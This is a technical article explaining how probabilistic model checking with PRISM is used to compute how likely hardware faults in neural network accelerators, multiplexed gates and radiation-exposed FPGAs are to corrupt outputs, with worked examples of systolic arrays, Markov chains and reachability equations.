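# Probabilistic model checking of hardware faults in neural network accelerators

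## Accelerators, hardware faults and reachability in Markov chains

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to reach a given condition. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states, with a fixed probability for each move between states, and a program works through every state to calculate the answer. The method can be applied to neural network accelerators, which are chips, or parts of chips, built to run neural networks quickly. A fault may change the network's output, or later arithmetic may cancel its effect, and the method gives the probability that the output changes. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Kundu, Soyyiğit et al., 2020) applies it to permanent defects in a systolic array, the grid of arithmetic units at the core of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU).

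The two main alternatives to probabilistic model checking are fault injection and worst-case proof. In fault injection, researchers introduce faults, usually in a simulated chip, and count the outcomes. In worst-case proof, they try to show that no fault of a stated kind can change the network's answer.

### A layer as a matrix multiplication

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and produces another list for the next layer. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, write the *i*-th output of a layer in two steps:

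yᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + … + bᵢ, and then φ(yᵢ)

The a's are the incoming activations, the w's are weights fixed by training, bᵢ is a constant, and φ is a simple non-linear function. Together, the sums in one layer are the product of a weight matrix and an activation vector. This product takes much more computation than φ. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, also reduce to a matrix product when unrolled.

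A systolic array computes the product on a grid of identical multiply-accumulate (MAC) units, each of which multiplies an activation by a weight and adds the result to a running sum. Each unit exchanges data only with its neighbours, in step with the clock. In the common weight-stationary arrangement, as *MIAO* (2026) describes it, the weights stay in their units while activations travel horizontally and partial sums travel vertically. In the alternative, output-stationary arrangement, each unit accumulates one output. A defective multiplier in a weight-stationary array can disturb every sum that passes down its column, whereas in an output-stationary array it disturbs the outputs that its own unit accumulates.

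For example, a 2×2 array can multiply the activations 3 and 2 by a weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, −3). Each weight sits in the grid at its position in the matrix. Column 1 should output 3×2 + 2×1 = 8, and column 2 should output 3×1 + 2×(−3) = −3. Loading the weights takes two cycles, one per row. The activation 3 then enters the top row from the left, and the activation 2 enters the bottom row one cycle later.

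| Cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 1) | Bottom left (weight 1) | Bottom right (weight −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×2 = 6 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | free | 3×1 = 3 | 6 + 2×1 = 8 | idle |
| 3 | free | free | free | 3 + 2×(−3) = −3 |

After the first cycle, the 6 moves down and the 3 moves right. Because the bottom row is delayed, the activation 2 reaches the bottom left cell at the same time as the 6 it has to be combined with. The top left cell is already free in cycle 2, so a second pair of activations could enter there.

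Real accelerators rely on this overlap. According to *SystolicAttention* (2025), M input vectors take M + 3N − 1 cycles to pass through an N×N array, including loading. In that time the array does the equivalent of M cycles of useful work. A single vector on a 256×256 array, the size of the TPU's, would therefore use 1/768 of the array's capacity. Operators batch inputs for this reason, and every input in a batch then passes through any permanent defect in the array.

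Each column ends in an accumulator. Most layers are larger than the array, so, as *VUSA* (2025) explains, the hardware splits the matrix into pieces that fit and adds up the partial results. One physical cell therefore handles several weights in turn. The first layer of the digit-recognition network that Zhang and colleagues tested has 784 inputs and 256 outputs. On a 256×256 array, each cell handles three or four of the layer's weights, and a defect in the cell can corrupt all of them.

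The running sums need more bits than the numbers that go into them. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) simulates an accelerator that uses 8-bit integers for activations and weights, and 32 bits for the running sums to avoid overflow. *SPMW* (2026), which presents a programming model for accelerators, uses the same widths in its example array.

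Two operations remain before the results can enter the next layer. The activation function φ is often ReLU, which replaces a negative number by zero and leaves other numbers alone. Quantization brings the wide sum back to a small number of bits. The hardware typically shifts the sum right by a few places, which divides it by a power of two, and clips anything outside the 8-bit range of −128 to 127. In the example, ReLU turns 8 and −3 into 8 and 0. Dropping the last two bits, that is, dividing by four and rounding down, then gives 2 and 0. (Kundu and colleagues apply the two operations in this order. Jonckers and colleagues rescale first.)

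### Faults and masking

A stuck-at fault is a permanent defect that holds one bit at 0 or at 1. In this literature, such faults usually come from manufacturing. Tests after fabrication can locate the defective MAC units, but discarding every chip that has one lowers the yield, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A transient fault, or soft error, temporarily changes a bit without damaging the hardware. Protons, neutrons and heavy ions can cause one by striking a memory cell. The standard name for such a bit flip is a single event upset, the term used in *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (Hoque, Ait Mohamed and Savaria, 2017).

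A stuck-at fault is present in every run of the network. How long a transient fault affects the computation depends on where it occurs. A flipped bit in a partial sum corrupts only that sum, but one in a weight register makes the cell multiply every incoming activation by the wrong weight until the next weights arrive. Hoque and colleagues study a more persistent case, reprogrammable chips whose wiring depends on the contents of a memory. A flipped bit in that memory alters the circuit itself, but the fault still counts as transient because rewriting the memory removes it.

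Many faults never reach the output because their effect is absorbed along the way, which is called masking. The weight 2 in the top left cell, which ends in the bits 010 in binary, shows how this works. If the middle bit is stuck at 1, nothing changes, because it was already 1. If the last bit is stuck at 1, the weight becomes 3 and column 1 outputs 3×3 + 2×1 = 11 instead of 8. Quantization removes this error, because 11 and 8 both give 2 when divided by four and rounded down. If the bit worth four is stuck at 1, the weight becomes 6, the column outputs 20, and the next layer receives 5 instead of 2.

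ReLU also masks faults. If a fault clears the last bit of the top-right weight, changing it from 1 to 0, column 2 outputs −6 instead of −3, but ReLU turns either value into 0. Clipping masks faults in large sums. For example, 600 and 5,000 both exceed the 8-bit maximum of 127 after a shift by two places, so both become 127.

Whether a fault is masked depends on small design decisions and on the input. If the quantizer in the example had rounded to the nearest whole number, 11 would have become 3 and the fault in the last bit would have changed the quantized result. With the second activation kept at 2, a stuck-at-1 fault in the last bit of the weight leaves the quantized result unchanged when the first activation is 0, 1 or 3 and changes it when the first activation is 2, 4, 5, 6 or 7. If these eight values are equally likely, the fault changes the result with probability 5/8.

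This 5/8 is the probability of an output mismatch, which is any numerical difference between the outputs of the faulty and fault-free accelerators on the same input. A mismatch may not be serious, because an image classifier picks the class with the highest score, and a slightly wrong score often doesn't change which class scores highest. Jonckers and colleagues call it a misclassification when the fault changes the predicted class, and they count these separately from numerical differences.

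### Markov chains and PCTL

Eight cases are easy to list by hand, but a network with many inputs and several layers needs a systematic description, such as a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC). In *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska and Parker define a DTMC by four components: a set of states, an initial state, a matrix P of transition probabilities and a labelling function. The entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step, and the entries in each row add up to 1. The labelling function gives each state the basic facts that are true there, such as "error". Time is measured in steps rather than seconds. A state in which the process has finished loops back to itself with probability 1.

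A path is a sequence of states in which each move has a positive probability. The probability of following a finite path from its first state is the product of the probabilities of its moves. The probabilities for the next move depend only on the current state, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects later moves.

The eight-input example fits this description. From the initial state, the chain moves to one of eight states, one for each activation, each with probability 1/8. The arithmetic after that is deterministic, so every later transition has probability 1.

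A chain can also contain loops. Take an imaginary accelerator that suffers soft errors (far too often, to keep the numbers simple) and has a circuit that checks for them. It has four states:

- *start*: a soft error corrupts a sum with probability 0.2, which leads to *corrupted*. Otherwise, with probability 0.8, the run ends correctly in *done*.
- *corrupted*: later arithmetic masks the error with probability 0.5, which leads to *done*. The checking circuit catches it with probability 0.1 and sends the accelerator back to *start*. With probability 0.4 the wrong result gets out, which leads to *error*.
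- *error* and *done*: the process stays where it is.

The chain can loop back to *start* because each new run has a fresh chance of a soft error. This loop would be wrong for a stuck-at fault, because running the same input again would reproduce the same corruption, and the chain would need extra states to record that.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a precise language for questions about a chain's paths. Its "next" operator, X, refers to the state after one step, so X "corrupted" is true of a path whose second state has the label "corrupted". From *start*, the probability of this is 0.2. The "until" operator, U, joins two conditions. A path satisfies A U B if it reaches a state where B is true, and A is true in every state before that. From *start*, the probability of not "corrupted" U "done" is 0.8, since the only such path goes straight to *done*. The "eventually" operator,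 F, is a special case of "until" in which the first condition is always true, so F "error" is true of every path that reaches an error state.

These path conditions appear inside a probability operator, P, which has two forms. Norman, Parker and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of NAND Multiplexing with PRISM*, illustrate both with a system that may shut down. The formula P≤0.01[F shutdown] means that shutdown eventually occurs with probability at most 0.01, which is either true or false in a given state. The query P=?[F shutdown] gives the probability itself. Norman and colleagues find the query more useful in practice. This makes sense for faults, because a designer who learns only that the error probability exceeds 0.01 doesn't know by how much. The bounded form can serve as a requirement that a design must meet, and it can also be part of a larger formula, where a number would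 make no sense.

### Solving for the probability of an error

The query P=?[F "error"] returns a reachability probability, which is the probability that a path ever enters a state labelled "error". A path may loop any number of times before reaching one, so adding up the probabilities of individual paths could go on forever. Model checkers instead set up one equation for each state s, where x(s) is the probability of reaching an error from s.

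1. If s is an error state, x(s) = 1.
2. If no path leads from s to an error state, x(s) = 0.
3. For every other state, x(s) is the average of the values of its successors, weighted by the transition probabilities.

The third rule follows from considering one step at a time. Applying the second requires a separate search of the transition graph, based only on which states connect to each other. Without the second rule, the equations could have many solutions. In the example, *done* leads only to itself, so the averaging rule would give x(done) = x(done), which any number satisfies.

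For the accelerator with the checking circuit, the first two rules give x(error) = 1 and x(done) = 0. The third gives

x(start) = 0.2 · x(corrupted) + 0.8 · 0

x(corrupted) = 0.4 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 + 0.1 · x(start)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(start) = 0.08 + 0.02 · x(start), so 0.98 · x(start) = 0.08 and x(start) = 4/49, or about 0.0816. The probability of reaching an error from *corrupted* is 20/49, or about 0.408. In *start*, the claim P≤0.01[F "error"] is therefore false and P≤0.1[F "error"] is true.

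Summing the probabilities of all paths to *error* also gives 4/49. The direct path has probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and each detour through the checking circuit multiplies this by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the sum is 0.08 × (1 + 0.02 + 0.02² + …) = 4/49. Teaching material for PRISM applies the same two methods to a die simulated with coin flips, and both give 1/6 as the probability of a six.

### PRISM

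Kundu and colleagues used PRISM, a free and open-source program. Kwiatkowska and Parker, who work on it, call it the leading tool in the area. Its development began at the University of Birmingham in 1998, and it has more than 400 case studies, according to a presentation of PRISM (2024). The current version, 4.11, dates from 9 October 2026.

The user describes a system with variables and guarded commands. A guarded command has a condition and one or more updates, each with a probability, which apply when the condition is true. PRISM builds the full chain from this description. Every added bit can double the number of states, and PRISM handles this mainly by storing the chain as a decision diagram. The diagram tests the bits of a state one at a time, branches on the result and merges identical branches. If twenty bits describe a state but a probability depends on only two of them, a few nodes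 can replace a table of a million entries.

The saving depends on how regular the model is. According to the PRISM manual page *Computation engines*, the fully diagram-based engine can handle extremely large models if they have a lot of structure, but often performs poorly when they contain many distinct probabilities. The default engine compromises by keeping the transitions in a diagram and the values x(s) in an ordinary array, and the array limits the size of network it can check.

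### What "exact" means

Kwiatkowska and Parker write that probabilistic model checking gives "numerically exact answers", and Hoque et al. and Kundu et al. repeat the phrase. All of them contrast model checking with simulation, which estimates a probability from a random sample of runs. Model checking covers every path of the chain, so its answer has no sampling error, but the arithmetic is not necessarily exact.

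Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method, would solve the equations directly, but PRISM normally uses iteration. It starts from a guess, applies the averaging rule to every state, and repeats. In the four-state example, if both unknown states start at 0, the value for *start* runs 0, 0.08, 0.08, 0.0816, 0.0816, 0.081632, and so on towards 4/49. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, iteration stops by default when no value changes by more than one part in a million between rounds. Here that happens in the ninth round, with an error of about one unit in the eighth decimal place. If the values have not converged after 10,000 rounds, PRISM reports an error.

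A small change between rounds does not guarantee that the result is close to the true value. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, stress that the usual stopping rule can leave the result arbitrarily wrong. (Markov decision processes, or MDPs, generalise DTMCs by also allowing choices without fixed probabilities.) Suppose that a state leads to *error* with probability 10⁻⁷, to *done* with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise back to itself. The probability of eventually reaching *error* is 1/2, because the two exits are equally likely. Plain iteration from 0 raises the value to 10⁻⁷ in the first round. If the program is set to stop once the absolute change falls below 10⁻⁶, it stops after that round and returns 10⁻⁷ instead of 1/2.

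Interval iteration fixes this by running one sequence of values upwards from a lower bound and another downwards from an upper bound, stopping only when the two are close together. In the case just described, they start at 0 and 1 and are still almost 1 apart after one round, so the program continues. PRISM offers interval iteration as an option, and Kohlen and colleagues produced an implementation with a machine-checked proof of correctness. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026), the latest comparison of algorithms, recommends value iteration, including a variant called optimistic value iteration, as a sensible default.

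Chains without loops avoid the stopping problem. The program can work backwards from the final states, and it needs at most as many rounds as there are steps in the longest path. In the eight-input example, it takes one average at the end, of three zeros and five ones, which gives 5/8.

Rounding can still produce wrong results. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, tested a small loop-free chain in which the true probability is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸. Standard 64-bit arithmetic cannot represent that number and rounds it to 0.5. As a result, PRISM 4.7 in its default configuration wrongly reported that the probability was at most 1/2. PRISM's exact engine, which uses arithmetic of unlimited precision, gave the correct result, but it works only for relatively small models.

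Rounding is less of a concern for many fault models. If the inputs are a few bits wide and all their values are equally likely, the probabilities are fractions such as 5/8, whose denominators are powers of two. 64-bit arithmetic stores these exactly as long as the denominators are not too large. A discrepancy of 10⁻¹⁸ would also matter little to a designer who wants to know whether an error probability is closer to 0.1 or 0.6.

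The larger limitation is that the result depends on the model's assumptions. Norman and colleagues note that their values are exact for the configuration they studied and do not automatically carry over to another. Similarly, the 5/8 above is exact if the first activation is spread evenly over the values 0 to 7. If the activation is only ever 0 or 1 in actual use, the fault never shows and the correct value is 0.

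## The case for exhaustive model checking: results from earlier hardware

Engineers used probabilistic model checking on other unreliable hardware well before Kundu and colleagues applied it to an accelerator. They preferred it to simulation mainly for its complete coverage, which matters most when failures are rare. To estimate a probability of one in a million to within about 10%, a simulation must produce about 100 failures, which takes roughly 100 million runs. A model checker does the same kind of calculation however rare the failure is.

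The method also makes it easy to compare designs. Failure rates and numbers of spare parts are constants in a PRISM file, so a designer can change one and run the analysis again. Norman and colleagues point out that if the designer knows only a range for the failure rate, PRISM can leave the rate unspecified within that range and compute the best and worst cases.

Finally, model checking gives results early in the design process, because a Markov model needs only a high-level description of the design and the failure rates of its components. Particle-beam tests and fault injection often need a finished implementation. Hoque, Ait Mohamed and Savaria (2018) make this case for spacecraft electronics in *Dependability Modeling and Optimization of Triple Modular Redundancy Partitioning for SRAM-based FPGAs*. They accept that early analysis is less accurate in some respects and expect engineers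 to carry out fault injection and beam tests later.

### Von Neumann's scheme for unreliable gates

Norman and colleagues studied NAND multiplexing, a scheme that John von Neumann devised in 1952, when computers relied on valves that often failed. It builds a reliable logic gate out of many unreliable ones. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Von Neumann replaced the gate with N copies and each wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same bit. The bundle counts as 1 if nearly all its wires carry a 1, as 0 if almost none do, and as malfunctioning otherwise.

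The executive stage consists of the N gates that do the computation. Each takes one wire from each of the two input bundles, paired at random. A restorative stage then reduces the number of wires carrying the wrong value. It splits every output wire in two to make two identical bundles, pairs their wires at random, and sends the pairs through N more NAND gates. A NAND gate with two equal inputs inverts them, so the restorative stage has to do this twice to recover the original bit.

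In a very large bundle with perfect gates, if a fraction z of the wires in each input is active, a fraction 1 − z² of the output wires will be active. Norman and colleagues start with 90% of the input wires active when all of them should be. The correct output is 0, so the 1 − 0.9² = 19% of wires that are active after the executive stage are wrong. The first half of the restorative stage turns 0.19 into about 0.964, and the second half turns 0.964 into about 0.071. The restorative stage therefore reduces the share of wrong wires from 19% to about 7%, and another would reduce it to about 1%.

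The restorative stages consist of the same gates as the rest of the circuit, so they can fail too. Norman and colleagues assumed that each gate inverts its output with a fixed probability, independently of the others. They wanted to know how many wires and restorative stages a designer needs for a given gate-failure rate.

### Counting wires instead of tracking them

The first PRISM model gave every gate its own module. With bundles of 20 wires, the executive stage alone had more than 10¹⁴ states. The second model recorded only how many wires in each bundle were active, and covered the executive stage and one restorative stage in 78,311 states.

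The smaller model gives exactly the same probabilities. Suppose two wires in a bundle of four are active. They can be arranged in six ways, and a random shuffle makes all six equally likely, whatever the arrangement was before. The old arrangement therefore affects neither what happens next nor the final answer, since the reliability of the unit depends only on how many output wires are wrong. This means the model only has to track the number of active wires, which for a bundle of 20 reduces 1,048,576 possible patterns to 21 possible counts.

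The second model also processes the gates one at a time, although the real gates work in parallel. This does not change the results, because gates in the same stage do not affect each other and fail independently. The state records the current stage, the number of gates still to process, the number of active wires left in each input bundle, the number of active outputs so far and a few bits for the current gate. If 18 of the 20 wires in a bundle are active, the first gate draws an active wire with probability 18/20. If it does, 17 of the remaining 19 are active, and the second gate draws one with probability 17/19. Once a gate has both inputs, and if the failure rate under study is 0.01, the model adds the correct output to the count with probability 0.99 and the opposite output with probability 0.01.

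Reusing the same variables for every stage keeps the model's growth moderate as stages are added. According to PRISM's case-study page *NAND Multiplexing*, the 20-wire model grows from 78,311 states with one restorative stage to 997,631 with thirteen. The decision diagram that stores the chain grows only from 20,838 nodes to 20,866, because each stage repeats the structure of the one before. Wider bundles produce larger models. With 60 wires and seven restorative stages, the model has about 33 million states, and PRISM took ten minutes to compute a single probability from it on a PC with 512 megabytes of memory.

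### An error in a published analysis

While writing the model, Norman and colleagues found a mistake in *A System Architecture Solution for Unreliable Nanoelectronic Devices* (Han and Jonker, 2002), which analysed the same scheme with formulas. The paper treated the random pairing of wires as sampling with replacement, so if k of the N wires leaving one stage are active, each input of the next stage is active with probability k/N, independently of the others. But a real shuffle only rearranges the wires, so exactly k of the next stage's inputs are active.

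If two of four wires are active, sampling with replacement gives a probability of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 that all four inputs are active, and the same probability that none are. Neither can happen in the real circuit. The discrepancy shrinks as bundles get larger, but at practical sizes it can reverse a conclusion. For 20 wires and a gate-failure rate of 0.03, the mistaken model predicts that extra restorative stages make the unit less reliable, while the correct model predicts the opposite. Norman and colleagues add that the flaw changes Han and Jonker's curves only slightly and does not invalidate their assessment of the scheme's suitability.

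The episode gives model checking limited support. Formulas become difficult when the inputs of different gates depend on each other, as they do after a real shuffle, so it is tempting to assume the inputs are independent. In PRISM, the correct version takes no more effort to analyse than the mistaken one. But the researchers noticed the error themselves, when they had to write down exactly what the shuffle does. PRISM would have accepted the wrong description and computed precise probabilities from it.

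### When more redundancy makes things worse

Extra restorative stages help when gates rarely fail. With a gate-failure rate of 0.0001 and four restorative stages, the probability that the unit produces no wrong wires is 0.969 with 20 wires and 0.981 with 40. Going from five stages to seven adds little further benefit.

At a gate-failure rate of 0.1, extra restorative stages do harm because each adds more errors than it removes. In a very large bundle, if each gate inverts its output with probability ε and a fraction z of the inputs is active, the fraction of active outputs is (1 − ε)(1 − z²) + εz². With ε = 0.1, about 25% of the wires are wrong after the executive stage, 32% after one restorative stage and 37% after two.

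At a rate of 0.04, Norman and colleagues found that adding stages eventually lowers reliability with 20 wires and makes little difference with 40 or 60. The same formula predicts that restoration helps somewhat, with the share of wrong wires falling from 21% after the executive stage towards 15% as stages are added. The prediction probably fails for 20 wires because the formula follows only the average. In a small bundle, chance sometimes leaves well over half of the wires wrong, and later stages then push the bundle further towards the wrong value.

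Von Neumann put the highest tolerable gate-failure rate at 0.0107 for extremely large bundles, and later work put it at 0.08856 for general circuits. Both limits assume that the designer can add as much redundancy as necessary, so they don't show how reliable a circuit of a given size will be. Norman and colleagues computed the full distribution of wrong wires for particular sizes, which has features that a smooth approximation would miss. For example, at very low failure rates, even numbers of wrong outputs are much more likely than odd ones. This is because a single wrong wire going into the last set of gates appears in both input bundles, where it is usually paired with two different correct wires and so spoils two outputs.

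### Radiation upsets and periodic repair

Von Neumann's gates fail afresh each time they are used. Space electronics raise a different problem, because faults accumulate until something repairs them. Hoque and colleagues studied this in 2017 for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), the reprogrammable chips described earlier. A common remedy for flipped bits in the memory that sets their wiring is scrubbing, which periodically rewrites the memory from a protected copy. Scrubbing uses power, so a spacecraft with a tight power budget may do it only every few hours or days. (It would not help against a stuck-at fault.)

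The model is a continuous-time Markov chain because time matters here. Each transition has a rate λ instead of a probability, and it occurs within time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt) if no other transition comes first. Hoque and colleagues obtain the rates by counting memory bits. A 32-bit multiplier depends on 133,503 bits, each of which flips 7.31 × 10⁻¹² times per second in a highly elliptical orbit, so an upset hits the multiplier about every 11.9 days. For an adder, the interval is 38 days. These are worst-case figures because Hoque and colleagues assume that flipping any bit associated with a component would break it.

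The example circuit is a digital filter with two adders and two multipliers. It can still run with one of each, but more slowly, so when the system detects a failed unit, a controller reschedules the work on the remaining units. Detection coverage, C, is the probability that the system detects a failure. With two working adders, each failing at rate λ, the chain moves to the state with one working adder at rate 2λC. It moves at rate 2λ(1 − C) to an unsafe state, in which the filter keeps running with an undetected fault. Scrubbing returns the chain from any state to the one in which everything works.

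Hoque and colleagues compared four versions of the filter over a ten-year mission with a coverage of 0.99. The table shows the expected number of days the filter is not working or is running with an undetected fault.

| Design | Scrubbing every day | Every 4 days | Every 9 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spares | 52 | 425 | 1,049 |
| Spare adder | 48 | 393 | 987 |
| Spare multiplier | 18 | 220 | 716 |
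| One spare of each | 14 | 181 | 632 |

A spare multiplier helps far more than a spare adder, as their failure rates suggest, but it also takes up much more of the chip. When Hoque and colleagues divided expected throughput by chip area, the version without spares scored highest at all three scrubbing intervals.

Detection coverage had a large effect on reliability. For the version without spares, the probability of avoiding an undetected failure for three months stayed above 0.83 when coverage was 0.99, but fell as low as 0.39 when coverage was 0.95. A hand calculation gives a similar result for 0.95 coverage. With all four units working, failures occur at a total rate of 0.22 per day. If 5% go undetected, the chance of no undetected failures over 90 days is e^(−0.22 × 0.05 × 90), or about 0.37. The model's value is a little higher because a failed unit cannot fail again before the next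 scrub.

Other results are harder to guess. With daily scrubbing, a design with spares and a coverage of 0.95 is only about as reliable as one with no spares and perfect detection. With scrubbing every nine days, the design with spares is more reliable if its coverage exceeds 0.85.

The scrubbing intervals in the model follow an exponential distribution, whereas real scrubbing usually follows a schedule. If scrubbing happens exactly every nine days, a fault waits four and a half days on average for repair, but in the model it waits nine. The results in the table therefore probably overstate the time lost. Hoque and colleagues also assume that the controller never fails.

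A 2018 study examined triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a circuit do the same work and a voter takes the majority result. Two faults in different copies can defeat the vote. Dividing the circuit into partitions, each with its own three copies and voters, makes this less likely because both faults must hit the same partition. For a larger filter on a one-month mission with scrubbing every 15 minutes, the probability of finishing without a failure was 0.65 with one partition, 0.81 with two, 0.90 with four and 0.94 with eight.

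These figures assume perfect voters. When Hoque and colleagues gave the voters a failure rate of 0.005 per hour, four partitions became the best choice, because each additional partition adds voters that can fail. When they also assumed that 1% of upsets hit two places at once, two partitions were best. Changing the model took little work, which is the advantage that users of model checking stress. The results also show how much the recommended design depends on the assumptions about faults.

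### Passing gate-level results up to a larger model

A particle can also strike a logic gate and cause a brief voltage pulse, called a single event transient, which may reach an output. Following such pulses gate by gate through a large circuit quickly takes too much computation. *Probabilistic model checking of single event transient propagation at RTL level* (Hamad, Mohamed and Savaria, 2014) proposes analysing small blocks in detail, then using the results in a coarser model of the whole circuit. *Multilevel Modeling, Formal Analysis, and Characterization of Single Event Transients Propagation* (Bany Hamad, 2017) develops the method further.

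One such block is a full adder, which adds two bits and an incoming carry and outputs a sum bit and an outgoing carry. A change in any one input always changes the sum bit, so a pulse reaches it with probability 1. A change in the incoming carry affects the outgoing carry only if the other two inputs differ, which happens half the time for random inputs. The coarser model keeps only these probabilities, and PRISM combines them from block to block to analyse a long adder built from a chain of full adders. A pulse can move along the chain only through the carries, and its probability of reaching an output is close to zero after about four blocks.

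Bany Hamad's method is much faster than an earlier one that gave each input pattern a separate state and included a second, fault-free copy of the circuit for comparison. The earlier method handled a 16-bit adder in about two seconds but ran out of memory at 32 bits unless the user split the circuit into parts. Bany Hamad's method took 0.6 seconds for one fault location in a 256-bit adder. It can do this because its coarser model leaves out the inputs, which the block probabilities have already averaged over.

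This shortcut reduces accuracy. Bany Hamad's table gives a pulse on one of the two bits being added a 0.75 probability of reaching the outgoing carry, but the adder's truth table gives 0.5. The higher figure seems to include the case in which the other two inputs are both 1. In that case, the pulse takes two routes to the carry and their effects cancel, apart from a possible brief glitch. Bany Hamad treats signals as uncorrelated because tracking how routes interact can take exponentially more work, and considers the resulting overestimates safe.

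Branching wires are also difficult to model, because a pulse may continue along every branch. A DTMC that picks one branch at random would divide the probability between them and underestimate the risk. Bany Hamad uses a Markov decision process, which leaves the choice of branch open, and uses PRISM to compute the lowest and highest probability over all choices. For one input of a small benchmark circuit, these are 0.375 and 0.5.

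### What made these systems tractable

All of these circuits contain many copies of a few components. NAND multiplexing uses one type of gate, the first FPGA filter uses adders and multipliers, and the long adder repeats a single block. Researchers could therefore describe each type of component once and reuse the description.

Repetition reduces the number of states only if the copies are interchangeable, like the wires in a shuffled bundle. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker showed that a model checker can exploit this kind of symmetry in general. If swapping components doesn't change the system's behaviour, the model checker can merge all the states that differ only by such swaps and still get the same results. This can shrink the model by a factor of up to n! for n components. The FPGA filter model uses a simple form of this reduction, since its state records how many adders work but not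 which ones.

A model needs more states when its components are not interchangeable. In the partitioned filter, each partition has three states (all copies working, one failed, or too many failed), so eight partitions have 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. If all eight had the same failure rate, the model would only need to track how many partitions were in each state, which gives 45 possibilities. Hoque and colleagues kept all 6,561 because they wanted to allow partitions of different sizes, which fail at different rates. Systolic arrays raise a similar difficulty, because two identical MAC units that hold different weights respond differently to the same fault.

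Independent failures also helped, because they allowed Norman and colleagues to process gates one after another and Hoque and colleagues to build a large chain by combining small ones. Faults that affect two places at once complicate the combined model even when the number of states stays the same. For eight partitions, including double upsets raised the number of transitions from 47,858 to 129,506.

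## The Markov-chain model of a faulty systolic array

In the model of Kundu and colleagues, the user places one permanent defect at a specified location in the systolic array, and the model checker computes the probability that this defect changes the network's output. Only the network's inputs are random, whereas in the models of multiplexed gates and spacecraft electronics, random components failed at random times.

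Zhang and colleagues had simulated stuck-at faults gate by gate and found that four faulty MAC units out of about 65,000 could sharply reduce a network's accuracy. Kundu and colleagues wanted a probability that took every possible input into account. They presented their model at an IEEE symposium on testing in 2020, and as far as they knew, it was the first formal model of permanent faults in a neural network accelerator.

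### Random inputs, fixed arithmetic

The first part of the model selects the input values. Each input to the first layer has its own Markov chain, with one state for "not selected" and one for each value the input can take. A 4-bit input has 16 values, so its chain has 17 states. The user sets the probability of each value, which is 1/16 if all 16 are equally likely.

The chains for the different inputs all move in the same step. According to PRISM's *Composition and synchronisation*, commands with the same label in different parts of a model execute together, and the probability of the joint move is the product of the separate probabilities. The inputs are therefore independent of each other. Four 4-bit inputs have 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations, each with probability 1/65,536 in the uniform case.

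The published definition differs slightly in giving every input value its own label. Under PRISM's rules, four chains with those labels could only move together by all taking the same value, which would leave 16 combinations. Kundu and colleagues write that the model covers all possible sets of activations, so they presumably meant one shared label for the whole choice.

The second part runs a faulty array and a fault-free array side by side on the chosen inputs. It has five states, s₀ to s₄:

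1. From s₀, it reads in the inputs and moves to s₁.
2. If there are layers left to process, it moves from s₁ to s₂ and computes the layer's sums for both arrays. For the faulty array, it adds an error term that represents the defect.
3. It returns from s₂ to s₁ while applying ReLU and quantization to both sets of sums. The results are the activations for the next layer.
4. After the last layer, it compares the two outputs. It moves from s₁ to s₃ if they are equal and to s₄, the "error" state, if they differ.

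All of these moves have probability 1. The five states only outline the chain that PRISM analyses. The full state must also include the current layer and the activations in both arrays.

The query is P=?[F "error"]. By default, as PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics* explains, the program reports the answer for the initial state, in which no input has a value yet. Once the inputs have values, the rest is fixed, and the probability of an error is either 0 or 1. The answer for the initial state is therefore a weighted count of the inputs that fail:

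P(error) = sum of p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_N(x_N) over all inputs (x₁, …, x_N) for which the final outputs differ

Here p₁(x₁) is the probability that the first input has the value x₁, and likewise for the other inputs. If all values are equally likely, the probability of failure is the number of failing combinations divided by the total number of combinations.

### Locating the faulty cell

The array has R rows and C columns, and every layer of the network has N neurons. A layer may be smaller than the array, in which case it occupies only the N×N square of cells in the bottom left corner. Kundu and colleagues call this square the effective area. They number the rows from the top and use two other row numbers to describe where a faulty cell in row r and column c lies:

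- The inverse row number, rᵢₙᵥ = R − r + 1, counts rows from the bottom. The cell is in the effective area if rᵢₙᵥ ≤ N and c ≤ N.
- The relative row number, rr = r − R + N, counts rows from the top of the effective area. It shows which activation the cell receives.

For example, a layer of ten neurons on a 256-row array occupies rows 247 to 256. A cell in row 250 has inverse row number 7 and relative row number 4, so it multiplies the fourth activation by a weight from the fourth row of the weight matrix.

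The stuck-at mask, SM, is the place value of the stuck bit. Bits are numbered from 0, starting with the least significant, so a fault in bit SP has SM = 2^SP. For example, a fault in bit 3 has SM = 8.

Here, x is the activation that enters the faulty cell, w is the weight the cell should use, y = xw is the correct product, and Y is the correct running sum after the cell adds y.

### A stuck bit in the weight register

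Suppose a bit of w should be 0 but is stuck at 1. The cell then multiplies x by w + SM, so its product is too large by SM·x. The cells below it add their own products as usual, so the column's final sum is also too large by SM·x. If the bit should be 1 but is stuck at 0, the final sum is too small by SM·x. If the bit is stuck at its correct value, the fault has no effect.

Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe (2026), in *FLARE*, derive the same rule for a method of locating faulty cells. In their version, a stuck weight bit changes the column's output by plus or minus a power of two times the activation if the intended bit differs from the stuck value.

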